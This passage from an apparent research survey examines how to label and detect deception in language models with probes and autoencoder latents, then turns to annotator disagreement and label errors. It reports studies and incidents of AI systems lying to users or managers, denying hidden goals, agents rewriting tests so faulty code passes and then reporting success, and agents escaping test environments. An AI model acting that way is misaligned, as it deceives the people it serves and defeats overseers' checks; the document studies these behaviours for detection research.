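Smith and colleagues tested that assumption by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to see each prompt in deployment. All the models except Gemma rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom did so for the prompts from real users.

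These results make the label doubtful but don't show that the opposite label is right. A question about plausibility is a strong hint that something may be artificial, and the model may not have considered that possibility while it was answering the President.

The same doubt applies to a popular test in which the model plays Alpha, a trading bot that receives a tip company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. If the model says no, it has deceived the manager in the story, but it may not be trying to deceive the person running the conversation. A detector that fires here could be useful for debugging, but this doesn't show that it would fire on a model with its own reasons to lie.

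A labeller who reads only the start of a reply may mistake it for a lie. In an early version of one dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about making a virus harder for the immune system to fight, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to fool the user wouldn't add that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the demand for a letter conflicted with Gemma's tendency to refuse, though they allow that it may have intended to deceive and been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer. Other models may behave differently on the same question, so researchers need to recheck labels when they use a dataset with a new model.

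### When the prompt changes the belief

MASK and similar datasets measure a belief in a neutral conversation and assume that it survives in the one with pressure. The recorded label and the correct one are therefore

$$\text{recorded lie: } S \neq B_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{actual lie: } S \neq B_{\text{pressure}} .$$

They agree as long as the prompt doesn't change the model's belief. If it does, an honest statement can be labeled a lie.

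Smith and colleagues may have found a case of this when they told Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen and stopped only when given convincing contrary evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. In the MASK stories, by contrast, telling the model it could stop role-playing nearly always made it return to its real identity.

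Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was only following an instruction when it said "I am Qwen", because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, and neither did prompts to play more far-fetched characters. If they are right, Gemini's claim was false but honest. The models they tested also rated the prompts that led to this claim as far more plausible than MASK's, which suggests that a realistic story is more likely to change a belief. Dataset designers therefore risk inviting role-play with an unrealistic prompt and persuading the model with a realistic one. Ren and colleagues reduced the risk of persuasion by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

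Questioning the model within the original conversation doesn't show whether it is keeping up a lie or has changed its mind, because it would give the same answers either way.

A dataset also needs a rule for cases that stay unclear. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a judge model instructed to answer "none" when the evidence doesn't clearly separate deception from an innocent explanation. This avoids false accusations, but every unclear case is then counted as not deceptive. Suppose a latent fires on 60 transcripts, of which 30 are clearly deceptive, 10 clearly honest and 20 unclear. Its precision is 30/60 = 0.50 if the unclear cases count as honest, 50/60 = 0.83 if they count as deceptive, and 30/40 = 0.75 if they are dropped. It would be better to label unclear cases separately and report the range of precision.

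### Labelling known falsehoods instead

One reply to Smith and colleagues is to stop labelling intent and record only whether the model said something it believed to be false. Such examples are much easier to produce. But a model can also mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, which this label doesn't capture. Smith and colleagues suggest that an overseer could partly make up for this by asking follow-up questions and running the detector on the answers.

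Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, takes this approach. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models produced themselves. Al Zami and colleagues explain that it treats whatever a model consistently asserts without pressure to lie as the model's belief. The responses come from seven datasets, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes four of them in more detail.

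| Dataset | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|
| Convincing game | On instruction, the model tries to convince the user of something about itself that contradicts its established belief, for example that it is human |
| Instructed deception | The model says something it believes to be false after an instruction to deceive |
| Insider trading | The trading bot gives its manager a false account of its trade |
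| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks an answer to a hazardous question that contradicts the one it gives without pressure |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when it does know |
| Gender secret | A model trained to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it |
| Soft trigger | A model trained to respond to a trigger gives a false answer when the trigger appears |

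This variety is the benchmark's main strength, but it does not remove the problems of role-play and changed belief. Smith and colleagues modelled their Qwen experiment on the convincing game, and their examples of ambiguous labels include the insider-trading story and an early version of the harm-pressure questions. Cooney and colleagues also found wrong labels in the harm-pressure data.

Even with correct labels, the wrong latent can score well. In the knowledge reports from Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, so a latent for "admissions of ignorance" would appear to detect lies very well.

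One direction in the model's activations flagged denials of knowledge, whether or not they were lies. It came from contrasting honest role-plays with role-plays in which the model denied what it knew. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer.

Al Zami and colleagues removed the effect of wording by comparing only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies with identical text. Their three main role-play directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range of random directions, which scored up to 0.733. A different direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, scored 0.793. It also beat random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The result is encouraging, but the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions,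 because the lies and the honest replies answer different ones.

It is easier to tell whether a model believes what it says when the conversation contains the truth. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call a statement a contextual falsehood if it contradicts a fact established earlier in the conversation, for example by a software tool's output. All other statements that the model knows to be false are introspective falsehoods. Labelling these takes further evidence of what the model knows, which can come from questioning it without pressure or from knowing what its training must have taught it.

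Contextual labels don't depend on which model is under study, so researchers can reuse them, which largely solves the scarcity problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts. For 76% of them, they took an existing dataset and added a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" with a true or false reply. However, a latent can score well by responding to any contradiction between a reply and the earlier text. Other models wrote nearly all of the replies, so a high score is also weak evidence that the latent fires when the model under study is lying.

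### Looking at real use

Labellers can compare what a tool-using agent says with what it does. If a coding agent rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes, and then reports that the program works, its actions are evidence against its report. Smith and colleagues see promise in this kind of evidence, but they expect many such cases to be reflexes that training happened to reward. In November 2025, they also thought it quite possible that models did not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

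There are now more candidate positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which agents broke out of their test environments, hacked organisations and tried to mislead people. Researchers would still need to investigate what the agent believed and wanted in each incident before using it as a confident positive. Real incidents are also too few and too varied to estimate recall precisely.

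Political censorship provides more examples of deceptive answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position. A judge model without the same censorship estimated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. The researchers labeled answers above 90% as deceptive and answers below 10% as honest, and left out the rest. Their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

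No one had to write a story to get these answers, which is an advantage. But the judge checks whether an answer is false, not whether the model believes it is false. The same models also gave truthful answers, which suggests that they had learned the truth but doesn't prove that they had it in mind each time. Leaving out the unclear answers probably also made the test easier.

### Hoping that detectors transfer

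A detector that works on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can check it without confidently labelled examples of strategic deception. Researchers can still check whether detectors transfer between the kinds of lie for which they do have labelled examples, and several studies in 2026 did so.

Transfer between topics is the easiest kind. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. But all the lies followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned that template.

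Probes have more difficulty detecting types of lie they were not trained on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. The probes were trained on the model's activations as it processed simple true and false statements, after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. With the standard instruction, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single alternative raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best type of instruction separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. Those separate choices were made after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is the most that choosing among these types could achieve. Probes trained on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception in those datasets.

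Moustafa and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of replies that either agree with the conversation or contradict it, and tested on Liars' Bench. The table compares these results with those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes only on contextual falsehoods.

| Study | Lies in training | Lies in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rift* | One template, one topic | Same template, another topic | 1.000 |
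| Natarajan and colleagues | Instruction to be deceptive | Convincing game | 0.984 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Instruction to be deceptive | MASK, known facts | 0.374 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Contradicting the conversation | Convincing game | 0.84 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Contradicting the conversation | Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Contradicting the conversation | Denying a hidden goal | 0.63 to 0.997 |

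An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually gave honest answers a higher score than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. A simpler explanation could be the wording, since nearly all the lies in that test are denials of knowledge and any probe that happens to give denials a low score will do very badly. The result also depends on the layer. Al Zami and colleagues used the same recipe to train probes at two layers of Llama, and on the same lies the probe at the earlier layer scored 0.109 and the one at the later layer scored 0.936. Even the better probe caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

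The best evidence for transfer comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They tested a probe on eight models, each trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, and its AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them. Their training data were far larger and more varied than in the other studies, which may be why they did better. But simply comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny the lie when asked gave a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probe's 0.908. A model whose lies can be detected this well by asking about them isn't much like the strategic deceiver that Smith and colleagues have in mind. Cooney and colleagues also used models trained to lie, and tested detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. They report that the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on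 trained ones.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that both sets of results could be right, because models may have some directions that distinguish truth from falsehood in general and others that do so only in one domain. It warns that a broadly trained detector may still miss new types of deception.

Smith and colleagues' conclusion still holds after these results, but more narrowly. Researchers can now test whether probes transfer to many kinds of known falsehood, and with enough varied data they sometimes transfer well. There is still no comparable test for strategic intent. The good results also come from probes trained on many thousands of labels. A latent can't be fitted to labels in this way, so a latent called "deception" needs a separate score for each kind of lie.

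### Two tests of latents for deception

Two studies from 2025 tested latents whose descriptions mention deception, and at first sight their results conflict.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used latents to predict lies. It introduced DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of replies. In one example, an app's system prompt mentions that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. One reply admits the incident and the other denies it. A reply is labeled deceptive if the earlier conversation directly contradicts it.

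Cundy and Gleave searched the descriptions of a set of existing autoencoders for words such as "lie" and "deceit" and found 1,598 matching latents. They recorded each latent's maximum, minimum and mean over the reply and trained a logistic regression on these values. With 3,250 labelled examples, the regression's AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a probe on the original activations. The probe also did better with only 300 examples.

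In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied what similar latents do while a model lies, and whether changing them stops the lying. They adapted a party game in which one player is secretly the leader of the opposing team. The model receives an invented game history in which it is that leader, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Each of the 38 models had between 2 and 30 attempts, and all of them lied at least once.

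During these lies, most of the relevant latents in a set of Gemma autoencoders did not activate, including "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues then turned more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B down to −1 or up to +1. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down latents for bananas, by contrast, stopped it from mentioning bananas.

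DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the samples are small. Still, the two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Cundy and Gleave tested whether the combined activity of many latents carries information about the label. The game experiment tested whether changing latents changes what the model does. A latent may be active when a reply contradicts the facts without helping to cause the reply. Such a latent will predict lies, but reducing its activity won't prevent them. Steering can also fail because the change is too small or because other latents have the same effect.

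Other studies have also found differences between prediction and control. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, general directions were useful for detection, but domain-specific directions were better at changing behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a gap between detecting deception and controlling it.

A good prediction from 1,598 latents says very little about any one of them. Imagine that the latents are independent and that each has a normal distribution of values with the same spread for lies and honest replies. If each has the same AUROC on its own, the best combination of $n$ latents has

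$$\text{AUROC}_n = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_1)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 0.903 with 1,598 latents, each one needs an AUROC of only 0.513, barely better than a coin flip. Real latents overlap, so they would have to be somewhat better than this, but all 1,598 descriptions could still be wrong. The classifier can also give a latent a negative weight and so benefit from a "deception" latent that fires more on honest replies.

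The most helpful comparison would be with the score of 1,598 latents that have unrelated descriptions, but Cundy and Gleave don't report it. Without it, we can't tell whether the descriptions contributed anything. The insider-trading part of DeLeeuw and colleagues' work gives some reason to doubt that they did. Latents there separated replies that made the trade from refusals, but the latents that differed most had descriptions such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data".

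The score also applies only to lies like those in DolusChat. Moustafa and colleagues trained a classifier on that dataset using all 131,072 latents of a Gemma 2 autoencoder, and it scored 0.67 on the convincing game and 0.31 on denied knowledge. A classifier using the original activations did about as well, scoring 0.67 and 0.35.

Successful steering wouldn't confirm a description either. Al Zami and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along a direction built from deceptive and honest role-plays, and the rate at which it disclosed an awkward fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20 over 27 scenarios. The answers also sounded more like the deceptive characters, so the direction may have changed the model's style of speaking and affected its honesty only indirectly.

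To check the description "deception and betrayal", a researcher has to test that latent individually and decide whether the description refers to the text or to the model's own conduct. If it refers to the text, the model's lies in the game are the wrong positive examples, and the latent's failure to activate on them is not evidence against the description. If it refers to the model's conduct, the lies are more relevant, but concealing one's side is part of the leader's role in the game.

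## When annotators disagree about a concept

Labelling deception is hard because much of the evidence is inside the model. For concepts such as "toxic", "harmful" and "manipulative", the labeller can often read everything relevant, but people still label the same text differently. Someone checking a latent described as "harmful advice" has to decide whose labels to use, and the same latent can score perfectly against one person's labels and badly against another's.

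### Three reasons for different labels

DICES is a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety by many people, who were asked to judge the chatbot's last reply. Their ratings contain several kinds of disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) derived simple rules that reproduced each rater's answers and looked for rules that did not fit safety experts' labels.

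Some disagreement comes from carelessness or misreading the task. When a user said something harmful and the chatbot answered safely, some raters still marked the reply as unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that these raters were judging the whole conversation.

In other cases, the text or the definition is ambiguous. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked annotators how a drug and a disease were related in different sentences. In one sentence, antibiotics were scarce during World War II, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Some annotators answered that antibiotics treat typhus, and others that they prevent it. Readers can infer either relation, but the sentence doesn't clearly express either one.

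People can also judge differently even when they understand the text and the question in the same way. In one DICES conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The flat-Earth case is also partly ambiguous, because the instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a false claim. A clearer rule would make the labels agree, but its writer would have to choose between the two judgements. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differing values are often hard to tell apart.

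Some disagreements between annotators are only apparent. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, sets aside cases where both answers are correct and cases where two annotators differ on one question only because they differed on an earlier one.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 texts as harmful, and 25 of these are the same texts. They agree on 25 positives and 925 negatives, so their raw agreement is 95%. This sounds impressive, but most of it comes from texts that hardly anyone would mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

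$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.95. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the probability that both would mark a text, or both leave it unmarked, if each marked 5% at random, which is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.045/0.095 ≈ 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

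Now imagine a latent that copies the first annotator exactly. Against the second annotator's labels, it has 25 true positives, 25 false positives and 25 false negatives, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Its AUROC is 0.74. If two annotators mark the same share $p$ of the texts, then

$$F_1 = \kappa + p\,(1 - \kappa),$$

so for a rare concept, kappa is close to the F1 that one annotator would get when scored against the other.

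The highest score a latent can reach depends on why the annotators disagree, and it can exceed 0.50. If both annotators label the same 100 borderline texts by coin flip, they will on average mark 50 each and share 25, as in the example. A latent that fires on all 100 then has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. No latent can be expected to do better, because nothing in the texts predicts the coin flips. But if each annotator consistently applies their own rule, a latent could follow the second annotator's rule and score 1.00 against that annotator, while scoring only 0.50 against the first.

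Individual people disagree with the majority label, so even a human wouldn't get a perfect score against it. A latent's score is therefore hard to interpret without a human score on the same labels. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *AltRA-Test* about language models that replace annotators.

### Recovering one correct label

The traditional view is that each text has one correct label and annotators report it with some errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. They were interested in medical records, but researchers now use the method for many kinds of labels. For a yes-or-no concept, it works like this:

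1. Start with the share of annotators who marked each text, and treat it as the probability that the text is positive.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they mark positive texts and how often they mark negative ones, weighting every text by its current probability. Also estimate how common positives are.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

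In step 3, the probability that text $j$ has the correct label $c$ is

$$P(z_j = c \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; p_c \prod_w e_w(y_{jw} \mid c),$$

where $p_c$ is how common label $c$ is and $e_w(y_{jw} \mid c)$ is the probability that annotator $w$ gives the label they gave when the correct one is $c$.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose 10% of texts are positive. A careful annotator marks 95% of positives and 1% of negatives, and two weaker ones each mark 60% of positives and 10% of negatives. If only the careful annotator marks a text, the odds that it is positive are

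$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} \times \left(\frac{0.40}{0.90}\right)^2 \approx 2.1,$$

which is a probability of 0.68. A majority vote would have called the text negative.

This approach is sensible when there is a fact to recover and people miss it for unrelated reasons. But it assumes that a correct label exists, and it can't test that assumption. It also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the correct label. People who share a view about what is harmful will violate that independence, because they will disagree with everyone else on the same texts.

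### Treating disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty reject the idea of a single correct label for this kind of task. They record how many annotators chose each answer and use the spread to measure how clear the text is. A single label for each sentence would hide the fact that their annotators all agreed on a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus but were split on the wartime sentence.

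They also question whether experts can resolve these disagreements. The medical experts in their study agreed with each other on only 30% of sentences, and on those sentences the crowd's most popular answer nearly always matched theirs. The experts were also more likely to mark a relation that the sentence didn't express, because they knew it was true.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. Plank accepts a single label for questions like whether a photograph contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, similarly argue that disagreement is a valuable signal, which the usual idea of ground truth leads people to mistake for noise.

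The main objection is that some disagreement is noise. Plank lists separating errors from genuine variation as an open problem. Aroyo and Welty flag annotators as unreliable when those annotators consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other annotator. This would catch someone who answers at random, but it could also catch someone who sincerely holds an unusual view that no one else in the group shares.

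Collecting enough labels to measure disagreement is also expensive. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 annotators per sentence to get a stable spread of answers, and most projects have far fewer. Suppose 40% of people would call a reply unsafe. A majority of five annotators would still call it unsafe 32% of the time, so a latent's score on such replies depends partly on who happened to label them.

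### One definition or many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset creators should choose between two approaches. Under a prescriptive approach, all annotators apply one written definition, and disagreement means someone misapplied the definition or the definition needs work. Under a descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset records the range of opinions. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate, but think a dataset has no clear use if its creators didn't deliberately choose one.

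They gave three groups of 20 annotators the same 200 Twitter posts but different instructions. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their results, assuming that annotators marked fewer than half of the posts as hateful.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied F1 of one annotator against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
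| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement between annotators, but a short definition didn't help at all. A latent's description is a short phrase, so it probably isn't enough to make annotators agree on what the latent covers.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels. Aroyo and Welty describe a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital. One set of guidelines treated geographic relations as static, so annotators had to record that she was located in the capital. Röttger and colleagues add that guidelines never cover every case and that writing them means deciding whose view to adopt, which can exclude people with less power.

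The descriptive approach can take dozens or hundreds of annotators per text to represent a population's views, and it doesn't provide the single label that precision and recall normally require.

Checking a latent against one written definition lets everyone see what it is being compared with, but a low score may only mean that the latent follows a different, equally reasonable definition. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that in HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, 42.6% of all disagreement is at the boundary between hateful and offensive. A latent that fires on both kinds of post will have many false positives as a detector of hate speech but might do very well as a detector of abusive language. Testing it against both definitions before rejecting it would be sensible.

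### Ratings of chatbot safety

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) documents disagreement about safety in unusual detail. It describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. For the smaller set, of 350 conversations, the researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from each combination of age group and ethnicity. Every rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was recorded as "unsafe".

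The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

Omar and colleagues measured agreement on this set at only 0.20 (Krippendorff's alpha). By the formula above, one rater scored against another would have an F1 a little under 0.5, compared with about a third for random answers. *PluriHarms* (2026), a newer collection of harm judgements, points out that these conversations weren't even chosen to be divisive.

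The experts often disagreed with the crowd as well. One trust and safety expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. The result differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Raters who blamed the chatbot for the user's remarks can't explain most of this gap, because that mistake leads to extra "unsafe" ratings.

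A gap of this size greatly affects a latent's score. If the experts called half of the conversations unsafe, a latent that matched them perfectly would have a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.54 against the crowd's majority label.

Experts and official tools are sometimes more lenient than other raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared image safety classifiers with a diverse group of raters, and every classifier missed many of the images the raters considered biased.

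It is less clear how best to group people who disagree. Oesterling and colleagues split the DICES raters by gender, age, education and ethnicity, and for most groups they found rules that identify conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They do not claim that demographic identity causes these differences. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do, but are expensive to collect. Members of the same community can also disagree, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines this for slurs that some members have reclaimed.

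### A latent that follows the smaller group

Researchers who use majority-vote labels can reject a latent that perfectly matches a concept some people hold. Suppose ten people rate 1,000 conversations. All ten agree that 40 are unsafe. Three of them also consistently mark another 160 as unsafe, perhaps because they consider changing the subject a harmful response to a false claim. Nobody marks the other 800.

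One latent fires on all 200 conversations that the three annotators in the minority consider unsafe. Another fires only on the 40 that every annotator considers unsafe. A majority vote labels only those 40 as positive, so the first latent has a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33, while the second scores 1.00 on both. Against the minority's labels, the first latent has an F1 of 1.00 and the second has an F1 of 0.33.

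One way to avoid choosing a side is to score the latents against the share of raters who marked each conversation. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the latent fires on conversation $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be that share. A version of F1 for shares is

$$F_1^{\text{share}} = \frac{2\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i + \sum_i s_i}.$$

For the first latent, this is 2 × (40 + 0.3 × 160)/(200 + 88) = 0.61. The full comparison is:

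| Labels used for scoring | Latent that follows the three | Latent that follows the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| The three raters only | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The seven raters only | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Share of all ten raters | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Share, if the groups were five and five | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Scoring against shares gives the two latents almost equal scores, which seems fairer, but it hides that each perfectly detects one group's concept. The ranking also depends on which annotators the researcher recruits, as the last row shows. Scoring the latents separately against each group's labels avoids both problems if the researcher knows what the groups are.

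Surprisingly, Dawid and Skene's method, starting from the vote shares, converges on the three raters' labels and estimates that the other seven miss 80% of unsafe conversations. This happens because the method treats raters as independent, which makes it very unlikely that three people would wrongly mark the same 160 conversations. The method finds the single set of labels that best explains the votes, regardless of which group has the better idea of what is unsafe.

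Omar and colleagues see a similar effect in a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. They take three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and check whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. In simulations with two groups of annotators, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated. With real ratings, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in every group. A researcher could run the same test on a latent by treating its firing as a label. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below about 0.1 even random answers can pass. Human agreement on the DICES conversations is right at that minimum.

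Scoring by group gives a latent more chances to match by luck, so the researcher should choose the groups in advance. Keeping every annotator's labels doesn't guarantee that a trained detector will learn minority views. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tested three increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this on HateXplain, and none recovered what the majority vote had discarded. The strongest, which modelled each annotator separately, correctly classified only 24.5% of the offensive posts that annotators disagreed about.

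### Contested texts and model activations

Very little research compares language models' activations with annotator disagreement, and published scores for individual latents on contested texts are hard to find. The nearest work uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) studies how embeddings are arranged for 10,753 tweets, each of which five annotators labelled as offensive or not. It cites and reproduces, with several models, an earlier finding that classifiers score an F1 of about 0.91 on tweets with unanimous labels but only 0.62 on tweets that split the annotators three to two.

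The drop doesn't show that the classifiers learned the concept of offensiveness poorly, because when five annotators split three to two on a tweet, they average only 60% accuracy against the recorded label. The same drop in a latent would be weak evidence against its description, whereas many misses on unanimous tweets would be a serious problem. A single score over all the tweets combines the two kinds of error, so reporting unanimous and contested texts separately is worthwhile.

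A latent's activation strength could contain more information than whether it fires. A latent for offensive language might respond strongly to tweets that everyone finds offensive and weakly to those that only some people do, so that its activation tracks the share of annotators who find a tweet offensive. But annotators may be split because a tweet is mildly offensive, or because some find it extremely offensive and others find it harmless. A latent that responds to how strong the language is would probably be weakly active on the mild tweet, but it might be inactive or fully active on the polarising one. To test whether a latent tracks disagreement itself, a researcher would need both kinds of tweet, with each annotator's rating of how offensive they are.

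## Wrong labels and what they do to a feature's score

Besides the labels that annotators dispute, a dataset usually contains some that are wrong because an annotator misread the text or the answer key had a mistake. These errors lower the score of even a perfect latent, and for a rare concept, a small share of wrong labels is enough to make it look useless.

### Three kinds of label error

The effect of label errors depends on which texts are likely to get a wrong label.

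- With random error, every text has the same chance of a wrong label. A software bug that flips 2% of entries would do this.
- With class-dependent error, the chance depends only on whether the text really contains the concept. Tired annotators might overlook 20% of positives but wrongly mark only 1% of negatives.
- With example-dependent error, the chance depends on other properties of the text. Annotators looking for medical advice might overlook it when the text doesn't name a medicine.

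*AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for methods that find wrong labels, distinguishes similar kinds of labeling error. Researchers often call all such errors "noise", but *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for irrelevant features in a concept dataset, which is a different problem.

Label errors in real datasets are mostly systematic, as Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They searched ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, using a classifier to flag examples whose labels looked unlikely, and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. By this measure, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true figure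 could be higher because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

Some of these errors, however, are closer to annotator disagreement. Among 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, Northcutt and colleagues counted 725 errors, but for 552 of them no label won a majority of the workers' votes. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the total.

### What a perfect latent scores

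Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that contain the concept, $a$ the share of positives that the labels miss, and $b$ the share of negatives that they wrongly mark as positive. A perfect latent fires on all the real positives and nothing else. A share $1-a$ of those texts have a positive label, so

$$\text{measured precision} = 1 - a .$$

The texts with a positive label make up $\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)b$ of the total. The latent fires only on those in the first term, so

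$$\text{measured recall} = \frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)\,b}, \qquad \text{measured } F_1 = \frac{2\pi(1-a)}{\pi + \pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)\,b}.$$

When annotators miss a positive example, a latent that correctly fires on it is scored as a false alarm, which lowers its measured precision. Wrongly marking a negative example as positive lowers measured recall, because a latent that correctly stays inactive is scored as having missed it.

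Suppose there are 10,000 texts, 200 of which contain the concept. The labels miss 20% of the positives, which leaves 160, and wrongly mark 1% of the 9,800 negatives as positive, which adds 98. A perfect latent fires on exactly the 200 texts that contain the concept. Only 160 of them have a positive label, so its precision is 0.80. There are 258 positive labels in total, so its recall is 160/258 = 0.62 and its F1 is 0.70.

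The next table keeps the same two error rates and changes only how common the concept is.

| Share of texts with the concept | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
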